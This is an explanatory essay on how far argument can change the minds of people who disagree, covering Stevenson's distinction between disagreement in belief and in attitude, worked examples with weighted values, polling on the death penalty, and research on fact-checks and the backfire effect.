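# Correcting beliefs and changing values: how far argument can reach people who disagree

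## Beliefs, values and the two kinds of disagreement

Persuasion across a difference in values is the attempt to change the mind of someone who cares about different things from the persuader, or who gives the same things different weight. Philosophers have mostly asked how far reasoning can achieve this, while psychologists and economists have measured what messages change in practice. Both groups face the complication that a person can come to support a policy she used to oppose in two ways. She may learn something about what the policy does, or she may come to care more about something it serves, and her vote is the same in either case.

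A *belief* is a view about how things are or will be, such as that a drug causes headaches or that a tax will raise a billion pounds, and it can be true or false. An *attitude* is being for or against something, such as a policy or an act. A *value* is something a person cares about, such as fairness or loyalty, that shapes many of their attitudes. If someone opposes a tax because they care about fairness, their opposition is an attitude and fairness is the value behind it, which will also shape their views on schools, inheritance and housework.

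People hold some values for their own sake (*final* values) and others only for what they believe those things bring about (*instrumental* values). In *Facts and Values*, the philosopher Charles L. Stevenson (1963) imagined a man who cares about reading and the arts only so far as they develop imaginative sensitivity. If he became convinced that reading dulls the imagination, he should stop valuing it, but what he ultimately cares about would stay the same. If he values imaginative sensitivity for its own sake, though, that value doesn't depend on beliefs about its results, so correcting those beliefs will not remove it.

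### Stevenson's union and company

Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, two people believe things that cannot both be true, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. In a disagreement in attitude, one person favours something that the other disfavours, or favours less, and no outcome can satisfy both. In one of his examples, two men are planning dinner, and one wants to eat at a restaurant the other dislikes.

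Stevenson added a condition to both kinds of disagreement: neither party is content to leave the other's view alone. This seems too strong, since two people who have never heard of each other can surely disagree about the death penalty. The revised edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* suggests separating the state of disagreement from the activity of disagreeing. Stevenson focused on the activity because he wanted to know how people deal with their disputes.

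A disagreement about what attitudes people hold is a disagreement in belief, though it is easily mistaken for a disagreement in attitude. For example, one person may think most voters will favour a new tax while another thinks they won't. A poll could settle this, and the two may want the same thing themselves.

Most serious disputes contain both kinds of disagreement, and Stevenson's main example is a quarrel over pay. A union representative argues that the workers should earn more, and the company's representative replies that their pay should not rise. They clearly disagree in attitude, because one favors higher wages and the other opposes them. They probably also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit.

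In Stevenson's view, the disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument is over. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will accept this but call it irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the present wage. If the company agrees to the raise while still disputing the cost-of-living figures, the union will happily drop the figures. But neither side will consider the matter closed if they agree on every figure and still want different wages.

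Attitudes often depend on beliefs (a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after coming to believe that it burns), so agreement on the facts often brings agreement on what to do. But Stevenson saw no guarantee of this. Two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic, overlook no evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He presented this as a logical possibility and declined to say how often it happens. He recommended the opposite assumption, that full knowledge would bring everyone into agreement, as a working rule because it leads people to look for factual disagreements they have missed. But he thought it was unsupported as a prediction.

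Stevenson gave two illustrations, both about a public dole for the unemployed, and they differ more than he acknowledged. In the first, a sympathetic man and a cold man know all the consequences of the dole but still disagree about it because they care about different things. In the second, a poor, unemployed man disagrees with a rich man. These two may care equally about their own incomes, but the dole would raise the poor man's income at the rich man's expense. Their attitudes still clash, but a bargain looks more promising than an argument about values.

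Yale denied Stevenson tenure in the 1940s, apparently because he had argued that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution. Many philosophers also reject his theory of moral judgment, which holds that calling something wrong is at least partly a matter of having an attitude to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* sets out a rival view, on which Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it, simply hold incompatible beliefs, as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth.

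Whether a moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes or of moral beliefs matters less for persuasion than one might expect. Even if Jane and Eric hold incompatible moral beliefs, they could agree on all the facts about farms, animals' nervous systems and human nutrition and still disagree about eating meat. In either case, more information about farms may not resolve their disagreement.

### Reason and persuasion

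In *Ethics and Language* (1944), which the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes at length, Stevenson divided the verbal methods of dealing with a disagreement in attitude into "reason" and "persuasion". A reason, in his sense, is any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. Persuasion relies on "the sheer, direct emotional impact of words", and therefore on metaphor, cadence, tone of voice, gesture and rapport with an audience.

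His examples of reasons vary. An opponent of a tax bill points out that it will burden the poor and hardly touch the rich. Someone who admires a man's kindness to an elderly friend learns that the man is after an inheritance. In a third example, a woman declares that breaking a promise is always wrong, and her companion reminds her of the many broken promises that have never bothered her. Unlike the first two reasons, this one is a fact about the person's own attitudes. She learns nothing new about promises, but she has to give something up if she wants to be consistent.

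A statement can count as a reason even if it is false or the hearer does not accept it, so a lie about the tax bill would qualify. Stevenson's distinction between two ways in which words work therefore does not separate honest influence from manipulation. That difference needs a separate account.

Stevenson did not think persuasion was disreputable. The sympathetic man can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to feel a sympathy he never had, and Stevenson thought that personalities grow only by such means. In practice, speakers combine persuasion with reasons. Martin Luther King's speech at the 1963 March on Washington gave reasons by naming particular injustices, and much of its force came from the persuasive repetition of "I have a dream". In ordinary English, "persuasion" covers both methods, and this wider sense is more convenient outside discussions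 of Stevenson.

### Weights and believed effects

A little arithmetic helps to show where each kind of argument acts. Suppose that a person's support for a policy is a sum over the things they value. Each value has a *weight*, which is how much it counts for them relative to their other values. Each also has a *believed effect*, which is how far they think the policy serves that value (up to +1) or harms it (down to −1). Multiply the two for each value and add up the results:

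support = (weight₁ × believed effect₁) + (weight₂ × believed effect₂) + …

This sum is a simplification, best treated as a way to keep track of beliefs and values, since people surely don't carry such numbers in their heads. The psychologist Rosenberg proposed an earlier version in 1956, in which an attitude depends on how important various goals are to a person and on how far the person thinks the object helps or blocks each one. Tuncalp and Sheth, two marketing researchers at the University of Illinois, tested that model along with two others on attitudes to three brands of shampoo, using eight benefits such as dandruff control and soft hair. Rosenberg's weighted sum predicted attitudes less well than Sheth's own model, which leaves out the separate importance ratings and keeps several dimensions of belief apart. Shampoo is very different from justice, and Rosenberg had been thinking of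 values like individual freedom, but the result is still a reason not to take the sum literally. According to the AURA Lab's *expectancy value theory*, critics of the whole family of models also doubt that people compute any such sum, and point out that deciding which beliefs to include is a judgment call.

In an invented example, Ben's city proposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. Ben cares about freedom to drive (weight 5), fairness to low earners (4) and clean air (1). He thinks the charge would restrict driving, be unfair to low earners and clean the air, so his support is −5 − 4 + 1 = −8. The table shows two ways his support might rise.

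| Value | Ben at first | He learns that low earners gain | He comes to care more about clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to drive | 5 × −1 = −5 | 5 × −1 = −5 | 5 × −1 = −5 |
| Fairness to low earners | 4 × −1 = −4 | 4 × +1 = +4 | 4 × −1 = −4 |
| Clean air | 1 × +1 = +1 | 1 × +1 = +1 | 9 × +1 = +9 |
| **Support** | **−8** | **0** | **0** |

In the middle column, Ben has learned, say, that the money will pay for buses and that most low earners in his city don't drive. In the last column, he has learned nothing new about the charge but now gives clean air nine times as much weight. He ends up indifferent in both cases, and a pollster who asked only about the charge could not tell which change had occurred.

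Ben's position on other issues would show whether his beliefs or his values had changed. Suppose the city next proposes a ban on wood-burning stoves, which Ben expects to clean the air (+1), hurt low earners (−1) and have no effect on driving. If he has only learned about buses, he opposes the ban, at 1 − 4 = −3. If he has come to care more about clean air, he supports it, at 9 − 4 = +5. The results differ because the corrected belief concerns only the charge, while the weight he gives a value affects his view of every policy that bears on it.

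We can also use the arithmetic to separate the part of a disagreement that comes from beliefs from the part that comes from values. Ben's neighbour Ana gives driving a weight of 1, fairness 4 and clean air 9, and she already believes that low earners gain. Her support is −1 + 4 + 9 = 12, so she and Ben start 20 points apart. Once Ben learns that low earners gain, the gap shrinks to 12. They now agree on every effect of the charge, so the remaining gap comes entirely from their different weights, as in Stevenson's wage dispute after both sides have accepted all the figures.

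Suppose Ana wants to win Ben round. What can she do?

Ana can correct Ben's belief about an effect of the charge, as with the buses. How far this shifts him depends on his weights, not hers. The evidence about low earners shifts him by 8 points, but it would shift him by only 2 if his weight on fairness were 1. Studies of air quality would do little to persuade him, because he already believes the charge will clean the air and hardly cares about that. Ana may still be tempted to bring them because clean air matters most to her.

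Ana can connect the charge to a value Ben already holds but hasn't applied to it. Perhaps he gives a weight of 3 to evenings with his children, and it has never occurred to him that emptier roads would get him home sooner. Adding that effect moves his total from −8 to −5. The calculation treats this as another changed belief, with an effect going from 0 to +1. But Ana has to approach the conversation differently, because Ben had no mistaken view to correct and she needs to know what he cares about before she can start.

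Third, Ana can show that the weights Ben uses here conflict with the ones he uses elsewhere. Suppose he supported a ban on cars outside his daughter's school for the sake of cleaner air, even though it also restricted driving. By his stated weights, that ban scores −5 + 1 = −4, so he should have opposed it. Ana can press him on this, much as the companion in Stevenson's example pressed the woman about promises, but she can't control how he answers. He might decide that clean air matters more to him than he had admitted, or that the school ban was a mistake. He might also find a real difference between the cases, such as the presence of children at the school.

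Last, she can try to change a weight directly, by making Ben care more about clean air without telling him anything new about the charge or his own record. Stevenson's moving description of the poor is an example of this approach.

A changed weight does not always mean a changed final value, however. Ben may care about clean air only because he cares about health. If he gives health a weight of 10 and thinks dirty air does it little harm (0.1), clean air gets a weight of 1. If he then learns that dirty air is seriously bad for him, the 0.1 becomes 0.9 and the weight of clean air rises to 9. The last column of the table would then reflect another piece of factual learning, one step further back. Facts about consequences could have brought about the change unless Ben values clean air for its own sake or the weight he puts on health itself has shifted.

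### The same line in economics

Economists draw a similar distinction for practical reasons. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence on messages aimed at consumers, voters, donors and investors, sorts theories of persuasion into two groups. In belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what the receiver believes, whether or not the receiver reasons well. In preference-based models, it changes behaviour independently of beliefs. For example, an advertisement might directly alter how much someone enjoys a product.

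The difference between correcting beliefs and changing values matters because it affects whether persuasion benefits people. In a simple belief-based model with rational receivers, the existence of persuasive messages cannot leave receivers worse off, and more competition to supply information tends to help them. The benefit is less clear when receivers reason badly, or when messages work through emotion or by changing preferences. If an advertisement changes what a person wants, it is unclear whether to judge the result by the old wants or the new ones.

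The two groups of theories also make different predictions. If messages work by informing, they should work best on people who know least. The economist Ackerberg's study of commercials for a new yogurt fits this. One more commercial a week did as much for sales as a 10-cent price cut among households that had never bought the yogurt, but the effect was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero among those that had. If messages can work without informing, content that carries no information should sometimes matter. In South Africa, Bertrand and colleagues varied the letters a lender sent to its customers. A photograph of an attractive woman raised loan take-up by about as much as a two-percentage-point cut in the monthly interest rate, although the effects of the letters' persuasive features, taken together, were only marginally significant.

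DellaVigna and Gentzkow call the boundary blurry, since a picture may signal quality or draw attention to some facts and away from others. They also admit to stretching the term "preference-based" to cover so much. Like Stevenson's "persuasion", the category includes everything that works other than by changing beliefs, and a lasting change in someone's values is only one example. The borrowers who responded to the photograph, for instance, had almost certainly not come to care about anything new.

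## How to tell whether people disagree about facts or about values

The simplest way to find out whether a disagreement rests on a disputed fact is to ask each person what they would conclude if they turned out to be wrong about it. Someone who supports the death penalty only because she thinks it deters murder should say that she would stop supporting it if it didn't.

Gallup has tested how far Americans' support for the death penalty depends on believing that it deters murder. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Radelet and Akers, 1996) reports that 76% of respondents favoured the death penalty in 1991. When Gallup asked these supporters to suppose that new evidence showed it did not lower the murder rate, support fell to 52%. In 1986, the same question had cut support from 70% to 51%. Radelet and Akers reasonably conclude that belief in deterrence is a major source of support, but about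 two thirds of the 1991 supporters (52 of the 76 percentage points) said they would favour the death penalty even without it.

Those two thirds did not necessarily disagree with the abolitionists about values. In the same year Gallup found that support would drop to 53% if life imprisonment without parole were available instead, and Radelet and Akers note that many respondents wrongly expect a murderer who escapes execution to be free after a short sentence. A supporter might be unmoved by the evidence on deterrence and still change her mind on learning that the murderer will die in prison. So if she says that a fact would change her mind, that fact matters to her, but if she says that it wouldn't, we have ruled out only that one fact.

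The test also assumes that people know what would change their minds. At first glance, the later polls suggest that they don't. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Gallup poll finds decreased support for death penalty*, 51% of Americans in 1991 believed that the death penalty deterred crime. By May 2006, Gallup found that only 34% believed this, but 65% still favoured the death penalty. This could be read as Americans giving up their reason for supporting the death penalty while continuing to support it.

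A rough calculation suggests otherwise. In 1991, 24 points of support depended on deterrence and 51% of people believed in it, so a little under half of the believers would have switched if they had stopped believing. Belief then fell by 17 points, which should have lowered support by about 8 points to 68%, close to the actual figure. The match is weak evidence, because support rose to 80% in 1994 before it fell, and murder rates dropped a great deal in the meantime. To learn whether people correctly predict how their own support would change, someone would have to follow the same individuals as their beliefs change.

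People may also invent facts to suit their conclusions. Radelet and Akers cite a survey in northern California by Ellsworth and Ross, who asked whether capital punishment is needed to show criminals that society means business about wiping out crime. 82% of death penalty supporters agreed, compared with 3.1% of opponents. If people had judged its effects independently of whether they supported it, we would expect more opponents to think that it works but is wrong. Some respondents may have treated the question as another chance to say which side they were on.

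The blogger Scott Alexander uses himself as an example in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*. He knows that eating food with HIV-infected blood on it would almost certainly not infect him, but the idea still repels him. He writes that if he had to choose between eating it and making up a plausible but false reason why the experts were wrong, he would make up the reason. Refuting that reason would not persuade him to eat the food, since he could make up another. When someone replaces each refuted claim with a new one and keeps the same conclusion, it is worth asking whether they would still hold that conclusion if all their claims were false. In this case, the question is whether Alexander would eat the food if it were perfectly safe.

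### Why choices alone cannot settle it

People's actions, like their accounts of themselves, can be an unreliable guide to what they believe. Economists often infer beliefs from bets, assuming that someone who would rather bet on rain than on sunshine thinks rain more likely. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a case where this inference fails. A local expert on politics thinks a certain candidate will win an election, but she also considers him such a disaster for her country that no sum of money would matter to her if he won. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and a foreigner who watched her bets would conclude that she expects him to lose.

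In the standard theory of choice, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by its *utility* (how much she values it) and adds up the results. Her choices depend only on these products. If the utility of money can vary with how the world turns out (*state-dependent utility*, as economists call it), an observer can assume she assigns an outcome a higher probability and a correspondingly lower utility, and still explain every choice equally well.

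*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband has been paralysed by an illness and will either recover within a year or stay paralysed. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. For her, then, the chance of losing $10,000 if he recovers balances the chance of gaining $90,000, after the premium, if he doesn't. This could be because she is confident he will recover and values money equally either way. It could also be because she expects him to stay paralysed but would value money far more if he recovered and they could enjoy it together.

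| | She is hopeful | She is pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he recovers | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Utility of $1,000 if he recovers | 1 | 81 |
| Utility of $1,000 if he stays paralysed | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss from the policy | 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 81 × 10 = 81 |
| Expected gain from the policy | 0.1 × 1 × 90 = 9 | 0.9 × 1 × 90 = 81 |

Offering her more bets on his recovery would not help. A bet that pays *x* thousand dollars if he recovers and *y* thousand if he doesn't is worth 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* to the hopeful wife. It is worth 8.1*x* + 0.9*y* to the pessimistic wife, which is nine times as much. Multiplying the value of every bet by nine doesn't change their order, so the two women would always make the same choices.

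Likewise, Ben's −5 for freedom to drive under the congestion charge might come from a weight of 5 and a believed effect of −1, or from a weight of 10 and a believed effect of −0.5.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory most economists still use to infer beliefs from choices, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along. The usual response is to assume that utility does not vary with the state of the world. As Tsakas points out, this assumption is harmless for someone who only wants to predict which insurance the wife will buy. It matters a good deal to someone who wants to change her mind. If her doctor told her that nine in ten such patients recover, the hopeful wife would learn nothing, but the pessimistic wife, if she believed him, would no longer want the policy.

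One way to tell the two women apart is to ask the wife how likely she thinks recovery is. Economists tend to prefer bets because they want to know the beliefs a person is ready to act on, and the Californian survey gives another reason to be cautious about what people say. But her answer is still a kind of evidence that her bets on his recovery cannot provide.

One can also ask the wife what she would choose if the chance of recovery were fixed at, say, 90%. The hopeful wife would still be indifferent to the policy, and the pessimistic one would turn it down. Karni and Schmeidler built a formal method on hypothetical preferences like these, and Baccelli defends it. The method is a more exact version of the conditional test and has the same weakness. Nobody can observe a person choosing on the basis of beliefs she doesn't have, so the method relies on what she says she would prefer. Baccelli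 accepts this and argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

Tsakas prefers to keep using bets but change what they are about. Suppose the husband has entered a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took. A dollar is then worth the same to her either way, so her bets about the drug are a reliable guide to her beliefs. Suppose they show that she puts the chance that he got the drug at 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. She knows the overall chance is 50%, so she must think he has a 25% chance of recovering. She therefore puts the chance that he took the placebo and recovered at 20% of 25%, or 5%. Since he had a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she thinks his chance of recovering on it is 5 in 50, or 10%. The placebo does nothing, so this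 is also the chance she gave him before anyone mentioned a trial, which makes her the pessimistic wife.

The method requires its own assumptions, such as that the drug has no side effects she would mind. These are easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband can walk.

Choices across many cases can also help, provided the cases don't all depend on the same factual belief. Whether the wife books a holiday for two next summer might reveal something that another insurance policy would not. Likewise, Ben's view of the stove ban showed whether he had come to care more about clean air, because that view did not depend on his beliefs about buses.

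### Brandt among the Hopi

Philosophers have wanted to know whether any moral disagreement would survive agreement on all the facts. The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought most anthropologists' reports were no help, because they recorded which acts people approved of but not how they understood those acts. He did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and published it as *Hopi Ethics* (1954).

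Later philosophers remember Brandt's example of Hopi children playing with birds. The children sometimes caught a bird, tied it to a string and played with it so roughly that it soon died, and Brandt's informants did not share the objection most white Americans would have made. He looked for a factual belief that could explain this, such as that animals feel no pain or that an animal that suffers is rewarded in an afterlife, but he found neither. If anything, the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude.

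John Doris and Alexandra Plakias revived the case in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). They argued against a form of moral realism on which people who reasoned well from the same facts would come to agree about morality. A realist can try to attribute a disagreement to a factual mistake, self-interest or bad reasoning. Doris and Plakias thought that some disagreements resist these explanations, and took Brandt's birds as a likely example. They added research by the psychologists Nisbett and Cohen, in which American Southerners were readier than Northerners to excuse violence in answer to an insult, though both groups presumably agree about what an insult is and what a punch does.

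Michele Moody-Adams had already objected, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), that an observer can hardly establish that two cultures understand an act in the same way and differ only in how they judge it. A sceptical reader of Brandt might agree with her, because his search has the same gap as the Gallup question. He ruled out only the explanations he thought of. There may have been some belief about birds, or about what children learn from handling them, that neither he nor his informants thought to mention. But he looked harder than almost anyone else, and an opponent who says there must be a hidden factual difference should suggest what it is.

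Brian Leiter, replying to Doris and Plakias in the same volume, thought that they could have found better evidence in the history of moral philosophy. Moral philosophers have had centuries to compare their facts and correct one another's reasoning, but followers of Kant still disagree with utilitarians.

### How much values overlap

While Brandt studied one practice in one community, psychologists have asked very large numbers of people to rate how important various values are to them, and have compared the answers across groups. Researchers usually report the difference between the groups' averages. In *A New Way to Look at the Data* (2019), Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead instead reported the overlap, meaning how much of one group's spread of answers coincides with the other's. They used data from 86,272 people on 22 measures, including human values, moral attitudes and trust,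 and compared groups by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination. On average, two groups overlapped by more than 90%.

In further experiments, people who saw the overlap judged the groups more accurately, and felt more warmly towards the other group, than people who saw an ordinary chart of differences. The abstract of a talk at IMT Lucca, an Italian graduate school, includes the stronger suggestion that differences in values "are not the problem" in a polarised world.

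That is too strong. The six ways of dividing people up did not include political party, which is the division that most of the talk about polarisation concerns. Averages can also hide important differences. Suppose that two groups of equal size rate a value, that their ratings follow bell curves of the same width, and that the second group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The curves overlap by 90%. But if the groups differ by that much on each of ten unrelated values, their whole profiles overlap by only about 69%. Even on a single value, members of the second group are nearly twice as common among people whose ratings are at least two standard deviations above the first group's average, and activists may well come from that end of the curve.

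Ratings also show little about trade-offs. Two people can both call freedom and equality very important and still disagree about a policy that trades some of one for the other. Ana and Ben gave fairness the same weight and both cared at least a little about clean air, but they were still 12 points apart on the charge after agreeing on all its effects.

The finding undermines the idea that whole nations or classes have fundamentally different values, but it doesn't show that any particular dispute is about facts.

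### Values that shape beliefs

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, spent years collecting evidence that the beliefs and values behind a disagreement are not independent. His theory of *cultural cognition* holds that people tend to accept factual claims that fit the values of the group they identify with. He sorted people on two scales, one for how far they favour hierarchy over equality and the other for how far they favour individual freedom over the claims of the community.

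*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a scientist with excellent credentials was a trustworthy expert on climate change. The researchers varied only what he had written. When he called the risk high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians and 23% of hierarchical individualists accepted him as an expert. When he called it low, the figures were 47% and 86%. Both groups could sincerely say that they followed the experts and still hold opposite beliefs.

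A person like this can pass the conditional test by sincerely saying that she would support a carbon tax if experts agreed that the danger was serious. Argument may still fail to persuade her, because she also decides who counts as an expert.

In Kahan's best-known study, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, he and his colleagues gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. Some participants saw results for a skin cream, and others saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on the gun ban table they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives were further apart in their answers about the gun ban than the least numerate were.

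This part has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test on a large, representative American sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The wider theory also has a problem like that of the paralysed man's wife. Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed the evidence on climate change and pointed out that people who want only to be accurate can produce much the same results. Someone who already has reason to think the risk is low will sensibly doubt a scientist who calls it high, just as most of us would doubt a professor who said smoking is harmless. Few experiments separate people's values from their other beliefs, which they must do to show that values are at work.

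Kahan's scales may measure beliefs as well as values. Scientific American's *Many Differences between Liberals and Conservatives May Boil Down to One Belief* traces much of the gap between left and right to whether people think strict divisions are an inherent part of life. That is a belief about how the world is. If it leads some people to favor hierarchy, it also indirectly shapes the other beliefs that this value influences.

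### Ozy and Scott Alexander

The bloggers Ozy and Scott Alexander argued in 2018 about how much any of this should affect the way people treat their opponents. In the passages that Alexander quotes, Ozy held that some political differences are fundamental. On this view, conservatives have different goals from Ozy's and will sacrifice justice, equality and happiness to things that Ozy thinks worthless or ugly, while to them Ozy looks like an "incomprehensible moral mutant". Ozy saw room for compromise, because war would be unpleasant for everyone, but thought it was in Ozy's interest to shame the expression of conservative values and to bring up conservatives' children without those values.

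In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), Alexander granted that facts and values differ but denied that people divide neatly by their values. On foreign aid, for example, some people say that a country should look after only its own citizens, and others say that foreigners count equally. Yet some of the first group have given money to foreign countries hit by natural disasters, and almost none of the second want to move the health budget for poor Americans to clinics in Africa, where it would do more good. Alexander thinks that both groups have an instinct to help strangers and an instinct to put their own people first, and that each has turned one instinct into a principle and dismissed the other as noise. The differences are a matter of degree, and people's positions change. He wrote that half of the liberals who say they cannot comprehend opposition to immigration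 were against immigration themselves ten years earlier.

He did think he had found one real difference in values. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political question, but she thought it was good to create extra happy people and he did not. They debated it perhaps a dozen times without getting closer to agreement. He argued that if he disagreed more deeply with her than with most of his political enemies, it made little sense to treat politics as a war between two sets of values.

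The foreign aid example does show that few people give any value a weight of zero, but it doesn't show that the weights are close. The shift on immigration also supports the case for argument less than it might seem to, because Alexander himself says that people switched when it became convenient, and that nobody switched because of anything they learned in a philosophy class. Ozy could accept all of this and reply that values that change with convenience are exactly the kind that shaming and schooling can change.

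Alexander's follow-up essay, the one with the infected blood, suggests how such differences arise. Punishing wrongdoers deters them, but people seldom work this out. They get angry at a wrong, come to think of justice as a balance that crime upsets, and may end up wanting wrongdoers to suffer even if it prevents nothing. On this account, the two thirds of supporters who would keep the death penalty even if it didn't deter crime have come to value punishment for its own sake rather than for the purpose it once served. This makes their position easier to understand, but it gives no reason to expect evidence about deterrence to change their minds.

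In *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium*, Ozy considered whether everyone would agree about ethics at *reflective equilibrium*, meaning what a person would believe with all the relevant information, unlimited time and no inconsistencies. Ozy wanted to think so, and tested the idea on the writer Richard Hanania, who had written that he cares more about pronouns than about genocide. Ozy first thought that Hanania hadn't read enough about atrocities, but he plainly knew about them, and it seemed presumptuous to insist that he would change his mind. (Hanania replied in the comments that few people would want blue hair, which Ozy has, at reflective equilibrium.) Ozy reached no firm conclusion and proposed a truce, because most people care far more about choosing their own hair colour than about choosing anyone else's.

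A later reply to Alexander, *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, takes the opposite view from Ozy's first reply and suggests that nearly all these disputes are about facts. Before an American strike on Iran, YouGov found that only 23% of Republicans favoured attacking. CNN found that only 27% were opposed, but its question asked them to suppose that Iran was trying to build a nuclear weapon. The reply infers that most Republicans were waiting to learn whether this was true. It also infers that even those who opposed a strike regardless had factual reasons, such as fearing another long war or suspecting that the claim was propaganda.

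Two polls by different firms with different questions are weak evidence for this, and mentioning a bomb may frighten people as well as inform them. The reply also includes a better objection to its own argument. People adopt a position after checking the facts once, if at all, and then avoid checking again because they would lose friends or peace of mind if they changed their minds. According to the reply, it is hard to say why a standing preference not to look shouldn't count as a value.

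## Correcting beliefs about what will happen

Suppose Ana starts by showing Ben a council study which found that most low earners in the city don't drive and would gain from the congestion charge. The study will change Ben's mind about the charge only if it bears on something he believes, he trusts it, it changes his belief, and the new belief changes his attitude. The last condition depends on how much he cares about low earners.

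Each step can lose some of the effect. In the earlier example, Ben's support rose from −8 to 0 only because he completely reversed his view of what the charge would do to low earners. If he distrusts the council and his view moves only from −1 to −0.5, his support rises by 4 × 0.5 = 2, to −6, and he would still vote against the charge.

Experiments suggest that people usually accept corrections, at least for a while, but that changing their beliefs less reliably changes their attitudes. Before these experiments, researchers worried most that people would refuse to change their beliefs.

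### The backfire effect

In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported five studies in which people read mock news articles containing a misleading claim, with or without a correction. In two of the studies, the correction strengthened the false belief among people whose politics already inclined them towards it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a *backfire effect*. If it were common, Ana would do better not to share her study.

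Corrections rarely seem to backfire by strengthening the false belief. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this effect on 52 issues and did not find it on any of them. On about 80% of the issues, though, people's ideology affected how far they responded to the correction.

Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, when partisan feeling was high and a backfire seemed most likely. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first experiment tested a correction to Donald Trump's speech at the Republican convention, which had suggested that crime was rising sharply. It used two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people. One group read an article about birdwatching, a second read a report of Trump's claims, and a third read the same report with official figures showing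 a long fall in violent crime. Two more groups read the report, the figures and a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the figures and, in one version, also said that the FBI could not be trusted.

In the smaller sample, Trump supporters who saw no correction rated the change in crime at 4.17 on average, on a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a greater increase. Those who saw the official figures averaged 3.31. The two groups that also saw a reply from Manafort averaged 3.62 and 3.65, so his replies reduced the correction's effect but did not eliminate it.

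The correction also lowered trust in the official statistics. Trump supporters in this sample rated the accuracy of federal crime figures at 3.0 out of 4 after reading Trump's claims alone, and at 2.7 after reading the fact-check. So people can trust a source less because it contradicts them and still move their beliefs closer to what it reports.

In other cases, people's trust has little to do with whether the information is right. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was wrong. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended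 to find its answers more credible. The people a persuader most needs to reach will therefore often trust her evidence least, though the difference need not be bias, as Druckman and McGrath pointed out about trust in climate scientists.

Researchers still disagree about whether correcting scientific misinformation works. Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies and found that corrections had a small average effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed the analysis in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and concluded that such corrections do work.

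The effects of corrections may also fade. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) describes two experiments with nearly 7,000 people in which the gains from fact-checking were often temporary. But *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a lasting change on a subject where many people had expected facts to have little effect.

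### When beliefs change and attitudes don't

Trump's supporters changed their beliefs about crime, but Nyhan and colleagues found no significant change in how favourably they saw him. In the larger sample, though, his supporters' average rating of him fell by 0.21 points on a five-point scale after the fact-check, and the margin of error included both no fall and a fall of nearly half a point.

The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half the participants read a correction stating that unemployment had fallen in both states. His supporters' beliefs about unemployment became more accurate. Five days later, those who had read the correction were a little less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him.

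It isn't obvious that they should have changed their votes. Someone who wants tougher policing can accept that crime has fallen since 1991 and still prefer Trump's policies to Hillary Clinton's, and a voter who cares about honesty may have known for years that Trump exaggerated. Nyhan and colleagues also note that they corrected only one statement at a time, and that a series of corrections might have done more.

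Immigration gives a clearer test, because the mistaken belief could plausibly affect people's attitudes. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants there are. John Sides wrote in Good Authority, a website on political science, that he and Jack Citrin once found that the average guess was 28% of the population, when the true figure was 12%. People who guess higher also tend to be more hostile to immigration, which may be because they think there are so many immigrants.

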